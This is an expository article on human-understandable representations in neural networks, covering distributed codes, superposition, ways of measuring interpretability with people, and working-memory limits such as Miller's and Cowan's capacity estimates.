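# Human-understandable representations: working-memory limits and the case for sparse, independent factors

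## What a distributed representation is

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the elements, and nobody decides beforehand what any element will stand for. A human-understandable representation is a description of those numbers that a person can follow. Research on the subject draws on neuroscience, cognitive psychology and machine learning, and a recurring proposal is to re-describe each pattern of numbers as a few active properties, each of which can be understood on its own. The re-description is needed because of the way networks store what they have learned.

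### Units, activations and vectors

The computing elements are units, or neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of a whole layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. For example, three units with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.5 give the point (0.2, 0, 1.5) in a space with one axis per unit. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) defines a representation this way, as a mapping from a set of objects to vectors with one component for every unit. A direction in the space is a fixed proportion among activations. Moving along (1, 0, 0) changes only the first unit's activation, while moving along (1, 1, 0) raises the first two equally.

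Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a feedforward network, the vector at one layer determines everything the later layers compute. Anyone who could read that vector would have all the information available to the rest of the network.

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguish two ways a network can represent entities. A local representation assigns one unit to each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Smolensky illustrated both with NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input, a window of seven letters, was represented locally. Each position had its own pool of units, with one unit for each letter. Its output was distributed over units that stood for phonetic properties,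 each of which helped represent many sounds. The vowel in "we" had no unit of its own and was represented by a pattern, with the value 1 on the units for front, tensed and high-frequency, and 0 on those for back, stop and nasal.

Why put up with the more complicated scheme? Hinton and colleagues gave several reasons, of which automatic generalization is the easiest to see. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, then a change of connections that records a liking for onions in chimpanzees also raises the network's estimate for gorillas. They also had an argument from accuracy. Suppose that each unit responds to any point within a zone of radius r, that the zones overlap, and that the space has k dimensions. With n units, the accuracy with which the active units together locate a point grows as n·r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius improves accuracy 32 times. Each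 unit has become vaguer and the combination far more exact. (The scheme breaks down when many points crowd together, so it needs inputs in which few things are present at once.)

Distributed representations make a network harder to interpret. Hinton and colleagues remarked that a local unit acts as a "handle", which makes it easier for the theorist who built the network to know what its parts stand for. They added that this sense of understanding can be illusory if the whole web of interacting influences produces the network's behavior.

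### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that shows what an observer loses and gains, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) reuses it. The example has four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen possible objects, and every unit is either on or off.

A local code needs sixteen units, one per object. If the green-square unit is on, an observer knows everything about the object from that unit alone. But no unit represents green by itself, so the observer has to check four units to learn whether something green is in view. Olah warns that a simple statistical test for greenness would succeed here even without a separate unit for green.

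Eight units can represent all sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes if four units stand for the colours and four for the shapes. A green square turns on the green unit and the square unit. The green unit specifies the colour but not the shape, and it means the same thing whatever the shape is.

Four units can also represent the sixteen objects, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. Assigning these settings to the objects at random produces a dense code. Knowing that one particular unit is active narrows the sixteen objects to eight, but those eight need not share any feature. They might include a red circle, a blue circle and a green cross. Identifying an object therefore requires reading all four units.

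| Code | Units | Units on for one object | Objects left open by one active unit | Information per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 bit |
| Colours plus shapes | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.81 bit |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 8 | 1 bit |

The last column shows how much information each unit carries when there are sixteen equally likely objects. It uses the formula Hinton and colleagues give for a unit that is on with probability p, −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). The dense unit carries the most information by this measure, but it is also the hardest for a person to interpret.

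The colour-plus-shape code does not record which colour goes with which shape when two objects appear at once. A red circle and a blue square together turn on the red, blue, circle and square units. A red square and a blue circle turn on the same four. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

The same loss limits what later parts of the network can do. Suppose a later unit adds up weighted activations and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold. It can't fire for both black circles and white triangles without also firing for black triangles or white circles. To fire for the first two, the weights for black and circle must together exceed the threshold, and so must those for white and triangle, so all four weights must sum to more than twice the threshold. To avoid firing for the other two, the weights for black and triangle must sum to at most the threshold, and so must those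 for white and circle, so the same four weights must sum to at most twice the threshold. No weights can meet both conditions, although the task is trivial with the local code.

Colour and shape in this example are factors, meaning underlying properties of the world, or at least of the data, that vary across inputs. A feature is a direction in the network's activation space that stands for a factor, or for one value of a factor, as the direction of the green unit does. The literature often uses one word for both. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts as names that different fields give to the properties behind the data. The distinction matters because a network may have no feature for a factor that a person finds obvious, and may have features for factors that nobody has thought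 of.

### Composition and superposition

Thorpe's labels for his codes run from "local" through "semi-local" (colours plus shapes) to "high-distributed" (dense), which suggests a single scale. Spratling had already objected in *Local versus distributed* (2005) that the two terms invite misunderstanding and describe coding strategies poorly. Olah objects more specifically that "distributed" covers two different strategies. In composition, several features combine to represent an object, as green and square do for a green square. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units.

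Two benefits often claimed for distributed codes, generalizing well and holding more features than units, trade off against each other. A set of m on-off units has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they require 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same units can hold 2^m items. Four units can therefore hold four freely combining features or sixteen mutually exclusive objects. Recovering the items in the second case also requires a non-linear step.

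Mixtures are possible where composition is limited. With one object in view, the eight-unit code uses only 16 of its 256 patterns, because an object never has two colours or two shapes. Other features can use the remaining patterns. Thorpe's remaining code, the "semi-distributed" one, takes advantage of this. Units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, but unit A by itself means no particular colour. Colour and shape still combine freely, but an observer has to read them from sums of units.

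### Adding patterns

Smolensky had given the idea of combining by sums an exact form. Let Ψ(p) be the activation vector for a proposition p, such as "there is an elephant". A representation is superpositional if the vector for a conjunction is the sum of the vectors for its parts:

Ψ(p₁ and p₂ and …) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂) + …

His term is broader than Olah's. It requires only that patterns add, so it covers the eight-unit code, which has no more directions than units. Neural network research now usually uses "superposition" to mean that the added directions also outnumber the units, and so overlap.

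Trained networks appear to be approximately additive in at least some cases. Klindt and colleagues fed an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The first two activation vectors added up to roughly the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the network's activations matched significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while raw pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, and the match is only approximate, whereas the definition requires exact additivity.

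Adding patterns also has drawbacks, which Smolensky worked out. One is the binding problem again, since red + circle + blue + square gives the same vector whether the circle is red or blue. Another is that different sets of features can add up to the same vector. Linearly independent patterns, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, prevent this, but n such patterns need at least n units. A network with more features than units therefore can't guarantee that different sets have different sums.

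### Three features in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks stop keeping features at right angles when this improves their performance. They trained networks to compress artificial features into a smaller number of activations and then reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature was present. In one case, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the final step, a rectified linear function (ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network was purely linear and never stored more features than it had dimensions.

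When three equally important features share two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation vector by a feature's direction, component by component, and adding the results gives the readout for that feature. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so when only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the readout for each of the other two is −0.5, even though neither is present. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

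| Active features | Activations of the two units | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference entirely. When two are active, the network recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, the activations cancel, and the result is identical to an empty input. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Interference is less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

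Suppose feature 1 is redness, feature 2 is a dog's snout and feature 3 is a left-facing curve. The first unit goes to 1 for red and −0.5 for a snout or a curve. The second goes to 0.87 for a snout and −0.87 for a curve. If the first unit is at 0.5, the image may contain faint red, strong red with a snout, or strong red with a curve. Both units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Rotating the triangle doesn't change this. An axis can be at right angles to at most one of the three directions, so each unit always responds to at least two features.

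Units can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than units. If two features are represented in two units, each at 45 degrees to the axes, both units respond to both features, and a change of axes restores one meaning per axis. Under superposition there are more features than axes, so no choice of axes can give every feature its own. Oblique angles between features don't prove superposition either. Bau contrasts Elhage and colleagues with Park, Choe and Veitch, who argued in 2024 that directions for separately variable concepts are at right angles when the measure of angle corrects for how the network's output vectors co-vary. Such a correction can bring a skewed set of features to right angles, but m dimensions can't hold more than m mutually perpendicular directions under any measure of angle.

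Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far the toy results carry over. But they report that units corresponding to one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

### Reading such a code

If individual units are the wrong way to describe a representation, directions are the obvious alternative. They would be usable if the activations could be broken up into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features, a property that Elhage and colleagues call decomposability. Green in the eight-unit code is such a feature, and so is A+B in the semi-distributed code. Later researchers have searched for directions of this kind with methods such as sparse autoencoders, trained on the activations of real networks.

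Researchers can find directions without knowing what they mean, and they have not agreed on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They preferred to call a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Because this definition does not depend on human understanding, a complete list of a network's features could include many that nobody can interpret. That leaves open in what terms a person could read such a code, and how anyone would check that the reading was right.

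## What "understandable to a human" means and how it is measured

Machine-learning researchers call a model interpretable when people can understand it, but they disagree about what counts as understanding. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The definition doesn't specify which terms are understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to run experiments to find out which explanations people can use, and to build working definitions from the results.

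They also considered when an explanation is needed. Software that sorts mail by postcode and systems that keep aircraft from colliding work without one, either because mistakes do little harm or because people have tested the system thoroughly enough to trust it. They argued that explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely specified, which differs from uncertainty. An engineer who estimates a missile's position may be unsure of it but can calculate how large the error is likely to be. If the designers of a system optimized to control cholesterol never considered whether patients would keep to the treatment, however, no error estimate will reveal the omission. A doctor who can follow the system's reasoning might notice it. Scientific problems are also incompletely specified, because nobody can state in advance everything that would count as new knowledge.

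What makes a good explanation therefore depends on its purpose. A clinician at a bedside needs the reasons for one decision quickly, while a scientist who studies how galaxies form wants general patterns and can spend hours on them. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these local and global interpretability. A code with few active features per input would help most directly with local interpretability, since the full list of features may still be very long.

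### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. The most demanding kind is application-grounded evaluation, in which real people try the system on the real task. If explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with them. If a program gives homework hints, researchers check whether students do better on a later test. An important baseline is how much human-written explanations would help.

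Such trials are slow and expensive. A human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but gives them a simpler task that keeps the essential parts of the real one, and lay people can usually take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict a model's output. This method suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

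In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree (a branching series of questions that leads to a prediction) or the number of features in use, instead of running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that researchers may claim progress because a method is "more sparse" than its rivals, but only if experiments with people have already shown that sparsity is an appropriate goal. Without those experiments, a lower L0 (the average number of features active per input) shows only that fewer features are active. Counts are also hard to compare across kinds of explanation, because a prototype (a complete example case) can contain far more information than a feature.

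Researchers often don't test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 used phrases in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user feedback" and "human evaluation" but not "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had involved users, though even that share would leave most claims untested. Many of the tests were also weak. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought a method was explainable, and thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part.

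### Cognitive chunks

Before running experiments, researchers have to decide which properties of an explanation to vary. Doshi-Velez and Kim called the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks and listed several properties that might matter:

- the form of the chunks, which may be raw measurements, prototypes, or derived features such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases
- the number of chunks
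- their organization, since an explanation can define a new chunk from simpler ones and so reduce what a person has to process at one time
- the interactions between chunks, such as whether they combine linearly
- how the explanation expresses uncertainty

The paper tested none of these hypotheses. Two of them, if true, would support the later proposal to re-describe a network's activations as a few independent factors. Sparsity would be desirable if people understand explanations better when there are fewer chunks, as would independence if interactions between chunks make explanations harder to follow.

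The codes for sixteen coloured shapes show that having few chunks is not enough to make a code understandable. Each object turns on two units in the colour-plus-shape code and an average of two in the dense code, so the codes have the same L0, although the colour-plus-shape code uses a smaller fraction of its available units. A person can read the colour-plus-shape code one unit at a time, but not the dense code. L0 doesn't capture this difference because it counts active units regardless of how their meanings depend on each other.

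In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) derived similar requirements from work in philosophy, cognitive science and social science on how people explain things to each other. They concluded that a machine's explanations should break a prediction into simple components, each understandable without further decomposition, and should include only the most relevant facts. This gives the proposal some support, although the way people habitually explain things may not be the best way to understand a network. They also concluded that explanations should be contrastive, meaning that they should show why the model predicted one thing rather than another. A set of active features doesn't do this by itself. For example, knowing that "fever" is active doesn't tell us that a fever fits flu better than a cold.

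### Simulatability, decomposability and comprehensibility

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In a more practical sense, it is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

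He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. So no model is interpretable merely because of its type. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree or a linear model with a vast number of inputs. Trees have two sizes that can differ greatly. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 of them, but any one case passes through only ten. A feature code also has two sizes, the number of features it contains and the number active for one input.

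Lipton's second idea, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fail this requirement. Lipton also warned that intuitive readings can be fragile. In a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Each weight seems to have a meaning of its own, but that meaning changes with the company it keeps. (He also discussed algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it reaches a unique solution.)

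Later papers define these ideas differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's step-by-step version of simulatability doesn't imply this, because a person can add and multiply numbers labelled x₁, x₂ and x₃ without knowing what they measure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined, and uses "decomposability" to mean that people can analyze a model's components independently, which is closer to Elhage and colleagues' meaning than to Lipton's. Understandable factors would have to be both meaningful and separable, whereas the vaccination weight is only meaningful and an unlabelled term in a sum is only separable.

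A third notion, comprehensibility, concerns what a person can do with a model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) follows earlier work by Muggleton and colleagues in calling one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases from the same task. This definition is easy to measure and assumes nothing about what the model should look like. But people can correctly apply a rule that they don't and shouldn't believe, such as one predicting that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones.

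Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from justifiability, which is agreement with what a person already knows, and from plausibility, which is how likely the person is to accept the model as an explanation. They collected about 3,000 judgments and found no general preference for shorter rules. That result is about plausibility, so it doesn't show that people apply longer rules with fewer mistakes.

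Researchers can also test the older notions of simulatability and decomposability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people about mathematical formulas. It measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. There is no agreed protocol for measuring either, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

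### How the main tasks work

In forward simulation, a participant receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a participant who is told that a feature "responds to green" and shown a green cross would predict that the feature will be active. In the counterfactual task, the participant also sees the output and has to identify a change to the input that would produce a different output. Both tasks need a comparison group that doesn't receive the explanation, because some outputs are easy to guess.

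Other tasks ask whether the things that activate a feature belong together. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised word intrusion for topic models, which are statistical models that describe a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of probabilities for words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the five most probable words in a topic.
2. Add an intruder that is improbable in that topic, so that it is unlikely to fit by accident, but probable in some other topic, so that it doesn't stand out as a rare word.
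3. Shuffle the six words.
4. Ask which word does not belong.

Most people readily pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. Faced with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, and will agree with any designated intruder about one time in six. Chang and colleagues had eight people judge each set and defined a topic's model precision as

MP = (number of people who chose the intruder) / (number of people asked).

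The same procedure works for a unit or a direction if researchers start from the words that activate it most. But a unit can score well because its five strongest words fit together, even if it also responds, less strongly, to many unrelated words. Scores can also be too low. Chang and colleagues suspected that one of their models scored badly partly because its topics were correlated, so an intruder taken from a neighbouring topic could seem to belong.

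They also designed a topic intrusion task, which tests the description of a whole document. Participants read the document's title and opening sentences and see four topics, each shown as a list of eight words. Three are the topics the model weighted most heavily for that document, and the fourth is an intruder. Picking out the intruder correctly suggests that the model's choice of topics matches what a reader finds in the text. Klindt and colleagues suggest that word intrusion measures specificity (whether a feature responds only to one thing), while topic intrusion might capture sensitivity (whether it responds when that thing is present). The topic task is closer to how a sparse code would be used, because a person would have to check several active features against a single input.

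The police line-up instead tests whether an algorithm can recover the different meanings of a word from the vector that represents it. Arora and colleagues introduced it in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in all, and had college students describe each sense with eight related words. A line-up mixes the true senses of one word with senses of other words. For "bat", the true senses include one described by words such as "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave" and another by words such as "ball", "cricket" and "baseball", while a sense described by words such as "court", "lawyer" and "judge" is a decoy. The version given to people had twenty candidates, of which 3.5 on average were correct.

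The algorithm performed about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. Klindt and colleagues include the line-up among tests of how well people understand a network's representations, but the people who took it never saw the algorithm's code, and their scores served as a standard for comparison. A good score means that the code contains distinctions people also make, which is weaker evidence than showing that people can read the code.

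*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tests forward simulation for image networks by asking people to choose between two pictures. The "unit" is a feature map, a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. In the main version of the task, a participant sees nine images that activate the feature map strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. People who saw no reference images scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so higher scores reflect what participants learned from the references.

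Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the references could be. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone could predict moderate activations. It also doesn't guarantee that the unit has one meaning. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, and the references include both, a participant can choose a new photograph of a car correctly just by noticing that it resembles a car in the references.

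Experiments like this are expensive. A later one with the same design cost $12,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participant with a program that chooses the new photograph most similar to any one of the references, using another network to compute similarity. They also defined an Interpretability Index, the average pairwise similarity of the five images that most activate a unit or direction. The index would be lower for the unit that responds to cats and cars, because the average includes pairs of a cat and a car.

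The program's agreement with people reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only in early layers of the network. The 2023 paper therefore restricted its main analyses to an early layer. Klindt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the automated method maintained a "strong correlation with human judgment", which is a generous description of this evidence. The index is a proxy that human data support somewhat for simple visual patterns and much less for the objects and concepts of later layers.

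### Whose understanding?

All these measures depend on who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected expertise to change how a person groups information into chunks. A clinician may already group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, and so treat them as one item, while a lay reader would have to learn them as two. Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought experts might prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

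In Borowski and colleagues' task, people familiar with image networks did no better than lay people (p = 0.44, with 23 participants). Matching pictures relies on ordinary vision, so this result may not hold for features that take specialist knowledge to understand. Chang and colleagues had to remove proper nouns from their texts because success in early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Even technical training does not guarantee understanding. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using their explanation tool. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, which is how likely each answer is before seeing the evidence.

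In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) drew the more general conclusion that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. A model is transparent if people can inspect how it works, but they still have to reason about what they see, using whatever background knowledge they have. They can misread even a simple decision tree, because they tend to assume that the feature at the top is the most important, which need not be true. A very large tree is just as transparent as a small one, but it overwhelms the reader unless someone extracts the path relevant to a particular case.

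Sokol and Vogt's most relevant example is a sparse linear model trained on embeddings, which are vectors produced by another model. The sum has few terms, and a person can inspect every weight, but nobody knows what the inputs mean. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it is enough to refute the idea that sparsity alone makes a model understandable. The few remaining inputs must also mean something to the person reading them.

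### Are true features easier to understand than mixtures?

Researchers who extract features from a real network can't check them against the true factors behind the data, because nobody knows what those are. Klindt and colleagues propose to use interpretability as a substitute. Let I give every feature a score from 0 (uninterpretable) to 1 (highly interpretable), and let the score of a code f with M features be the average:

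I(f) = [I(f₁) + … + I(f_M)] / M

They assign the true features a score of 1 by definition. They then assume that a mixture of two different true features, g₁ and g₂, always scores lower:

I(a·g₁ + b·g₂) < 1

Here a and b are nonzero weights. For instance, a feature that responds to elephants is easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. Reordering the true features does not change the average, but blending them lowers it. On these assumptions, a method that reaches the maximum score has recovered the true features.

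This assumes much of what advocates of such codes need to show. If true features score 1 by definition, their score can't be evidence that people understand them. Scores that come from people can't be fixed in advance, and a real feature could score badly if it represented something like the undescribed chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagined. The 2023 paper avoids this difficulty by defining features in terms of what people can discern, but their interpretability then follows from the definition rather than being a discovery.

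Mixtures can also be easy to understand. Suppose someone generates rectangles by choosing the width and height independently. Log area is the sum of log width and log height, so it is a mixture of the two true factors. Yet people presumably understand "large" about as well as "wide" or "tall".

The assumption may still hold for most features, because a typical pair of factors is more like elephants and balls, which no single ordinary concept covers, than like width and height. Researchers could test the assumption by generating images from known factors and using one of the tasks above to compare how well people predict features that follow one factor and features that blend two. Until someone does this for a given kind of data, a high interpretability score is evidence that people can make sense of the features, but only indirect evidence that the features are the true ones.

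### Similarity depends on context

Klindt and colleagues point out another difficulty with their own approach. The tasks rely on people's judgments of how similar two things are. Suppose that people had a fixed distance d(x, y) in mind for each pair of inputs. The most interpretable feature f would then be the one whose activations reproduce those distances best, which means that it minimizes the sum, over all pairs, of

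| d(x, y) − |f(x) − f(y)| |.

Among the words apple, orange and android, the odd one out is android if the subject is fruit and orange if it is operating systems. The first answer requires apple to be closer to orange than to android, and the second requires the reverse, so no fixed set of distances can produce both.

People usually resolve this by inferring the context from all the words they see. Chang and colleagues' sets contain five genuine words, which normally make the common theme clear. The Interpretability Index only averages similarities between pairs of words, so it doesn't capture what the whole group has in common. The problem could also affect a person who reads several features together. A reader may find the label "apple" clear by itself but interpret it differently when "android" is active beside it.

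## How much a person can keep in mind at once

Someone who reads several active features together has to keep them in mind while working out how they relate to each other. Working memory, which holds and manipulates items for immediate use, has room for only a few. Machine-learning researchers cite this limit as a reason to keep explanations short, and they usually trace it to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) by the psychologist George Miller. Miller described two limits, both near seven, but argued that they are different in kind, and only one of them concerns how many things a person can hold in mind.

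### Judging magnitudes

In an absolute judgment experiment, a person identifies a stimulus without another one to compare it with. In Miller's main example, Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and asked listeners to identify each by its assigned number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones. They rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more.

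Miller measured performance in bits. Choosing among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so a listener who identified 14 tones perfectly would transmit 3.8 bits per tone. However many tones Pollack used, listeners never transmitted more than about 2.5 bits, the equivalent of identifying about six tones without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). A listener who can tell apart five high tones in one test and five low tones in another still confuses them when all ten appear in one series.

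Other senses gave similar results. People transmitted 2.3 bits about loudness, 1.9 bits about the saltiness of water and 3.25 bits about the position of a pointer on a line. The average over all the variables Miller could find was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

People can nevertheless recognize hundreds of faces, which Miller attributed to faces differing in many ways at once. Each additional property raises the total information a person can transmit but lowers the accuracy for each property. In one experiment, sounds varied in six properties with five possible values each, which makes 15,625 different sounds. Listeners transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 sounds. That is 1.2 bits per property, little more than a yes-or-no judgment.

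This limit would matter if someone displayed each feature's activation as a loudness or a shade of grey, because a reader could distinguish only a few levels. Printing the activation as a number avoids the problem. We can't infer from this limit how many features a reader can consider at once.

### Remembering lists

Miller's second limit, the span of immediate memory, does concern the number of items. Most people can repeat back about seven decimal digits after hearing them once. Each digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23. If memory were also limited by the amount of information, people should recall 23 binary digits but only two or three words drawn from a set of a thousand, since each word carries about 10 bits.

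Hayes tested immediate memory and found that people recalled about nine binary digits or about five words, which amounts to about 9 bits of information for the digits and 50 for the words. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately and found that the information people retained rose almost in proportion to the information in each item. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He suspected that seven appeared in both kinds of experiment by "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

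In the codes for sixteen coloured shapes, "green square" therefore need not take up more memory than "green" if the person remembers it as a single item, even though it conveys twice as much information.

### Chunks

Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person handles as one item because it is already familiar. He admitted that the definition was vague, since one could describe a span of five short words as a span of fifteen speech sounds. The difficulty has lasted, and Gilchrist (2015) still called the measurement of chunks a continuing issue in *How should we measure chunks?*

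The practical importance of chunks is that people can create them by recoding. Miller illustrated this with a sequence of 18 binary digits, about twice as many as people can normally repeat:

| Grouping | What the person remembers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 18 |
| Pairs | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 | 9 |
| Threes | 5 0 4 7 1 6 | 6 |

In the second row, 00 becomes 0, 01 becomes 1, 10 becomes 2 and 11 becomes 3. In the third, each of the eight possible groups of three gets a digit from 0 to 7, so 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0. All three rows contain the same information.

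Sidney Smith tested how well recoding works. His twenty participants could repeat nine binary digits, or seven digits between 0 and 7. If recoding took no effort, replacing each group of three binary digits with one digit from 0 to 7 should have let them repeat 21 binary digits. After studying the method for five or ten minutes, everyone improved, but by less than predicted. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat 36 binary digits by grouping them in threes, and about 40 by grouping them in fours or fives. Miller thought the participants fell short because translation has to be almost automatic. Otherwise, a person who is still translating one group misses part of the next.

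*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who recognizes nothing in them, but three to someone who sees the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. Grouping items this way depends on prior knowledge, so the benefit can be limited to one kind of material. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a man who could repeat up to 80 digits but had an ordinary span for words.

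A count of active features, such as L0, doesn't measure how much a person has to remember. Lipton gives the example of a node labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A doctor may remember that label as one chunk, while someone else would have to remember a number, an unfamiliar word and the fact that 150 is high.

### Four or seven?

Later researchers lowered Miller's estimate. People can stretch their span by silently rehearsing a list or by grouping its items as they hear them, so a span of seven digits may reflect fewer than seven chunks. When Nelson Cowan considered only measurements in which the number of chunks was clear, the average capacity was about four chunks. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) puts the capacity of the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults.

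Chen and Cowan (2009) tested whether this store is limited by the number of chunks it holds. They taught people some pairs of words beforehand, so that each pair became a unit, and presented other words singly. Participants repeated "the" during the test to prevent rehearsal. They recalled about three units, whether these were single words or learned pairs.

*Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review, gives four plus or minus one as the revised figure. But measured capacity varies with the material. Experiments collected in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* found spans of about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. In the subtitle of their 2024 paper, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra and colleagues ask whether the magical number is four, seven, or depends on what one counts.

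Researchers also disagree about why there is a limit. On the slot model, working memory has a fixed number of places, each of which holds one item. An item either gets a place or leaves no trace, in which case the person has to guess. Suppose someone has K places, sees N colours, where N is at least K, and has to decide whether one of them has changed. In the simplest version of the model,

P(correct) = K/N + ½ (1 − K/N).

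A person with four places in working memory would always answer correctly about four colours, and would be right 75% of the time about eight. Cowan's group found that a model of this type, with a single value for capacity, predicted the results of the group's trials very accurately.

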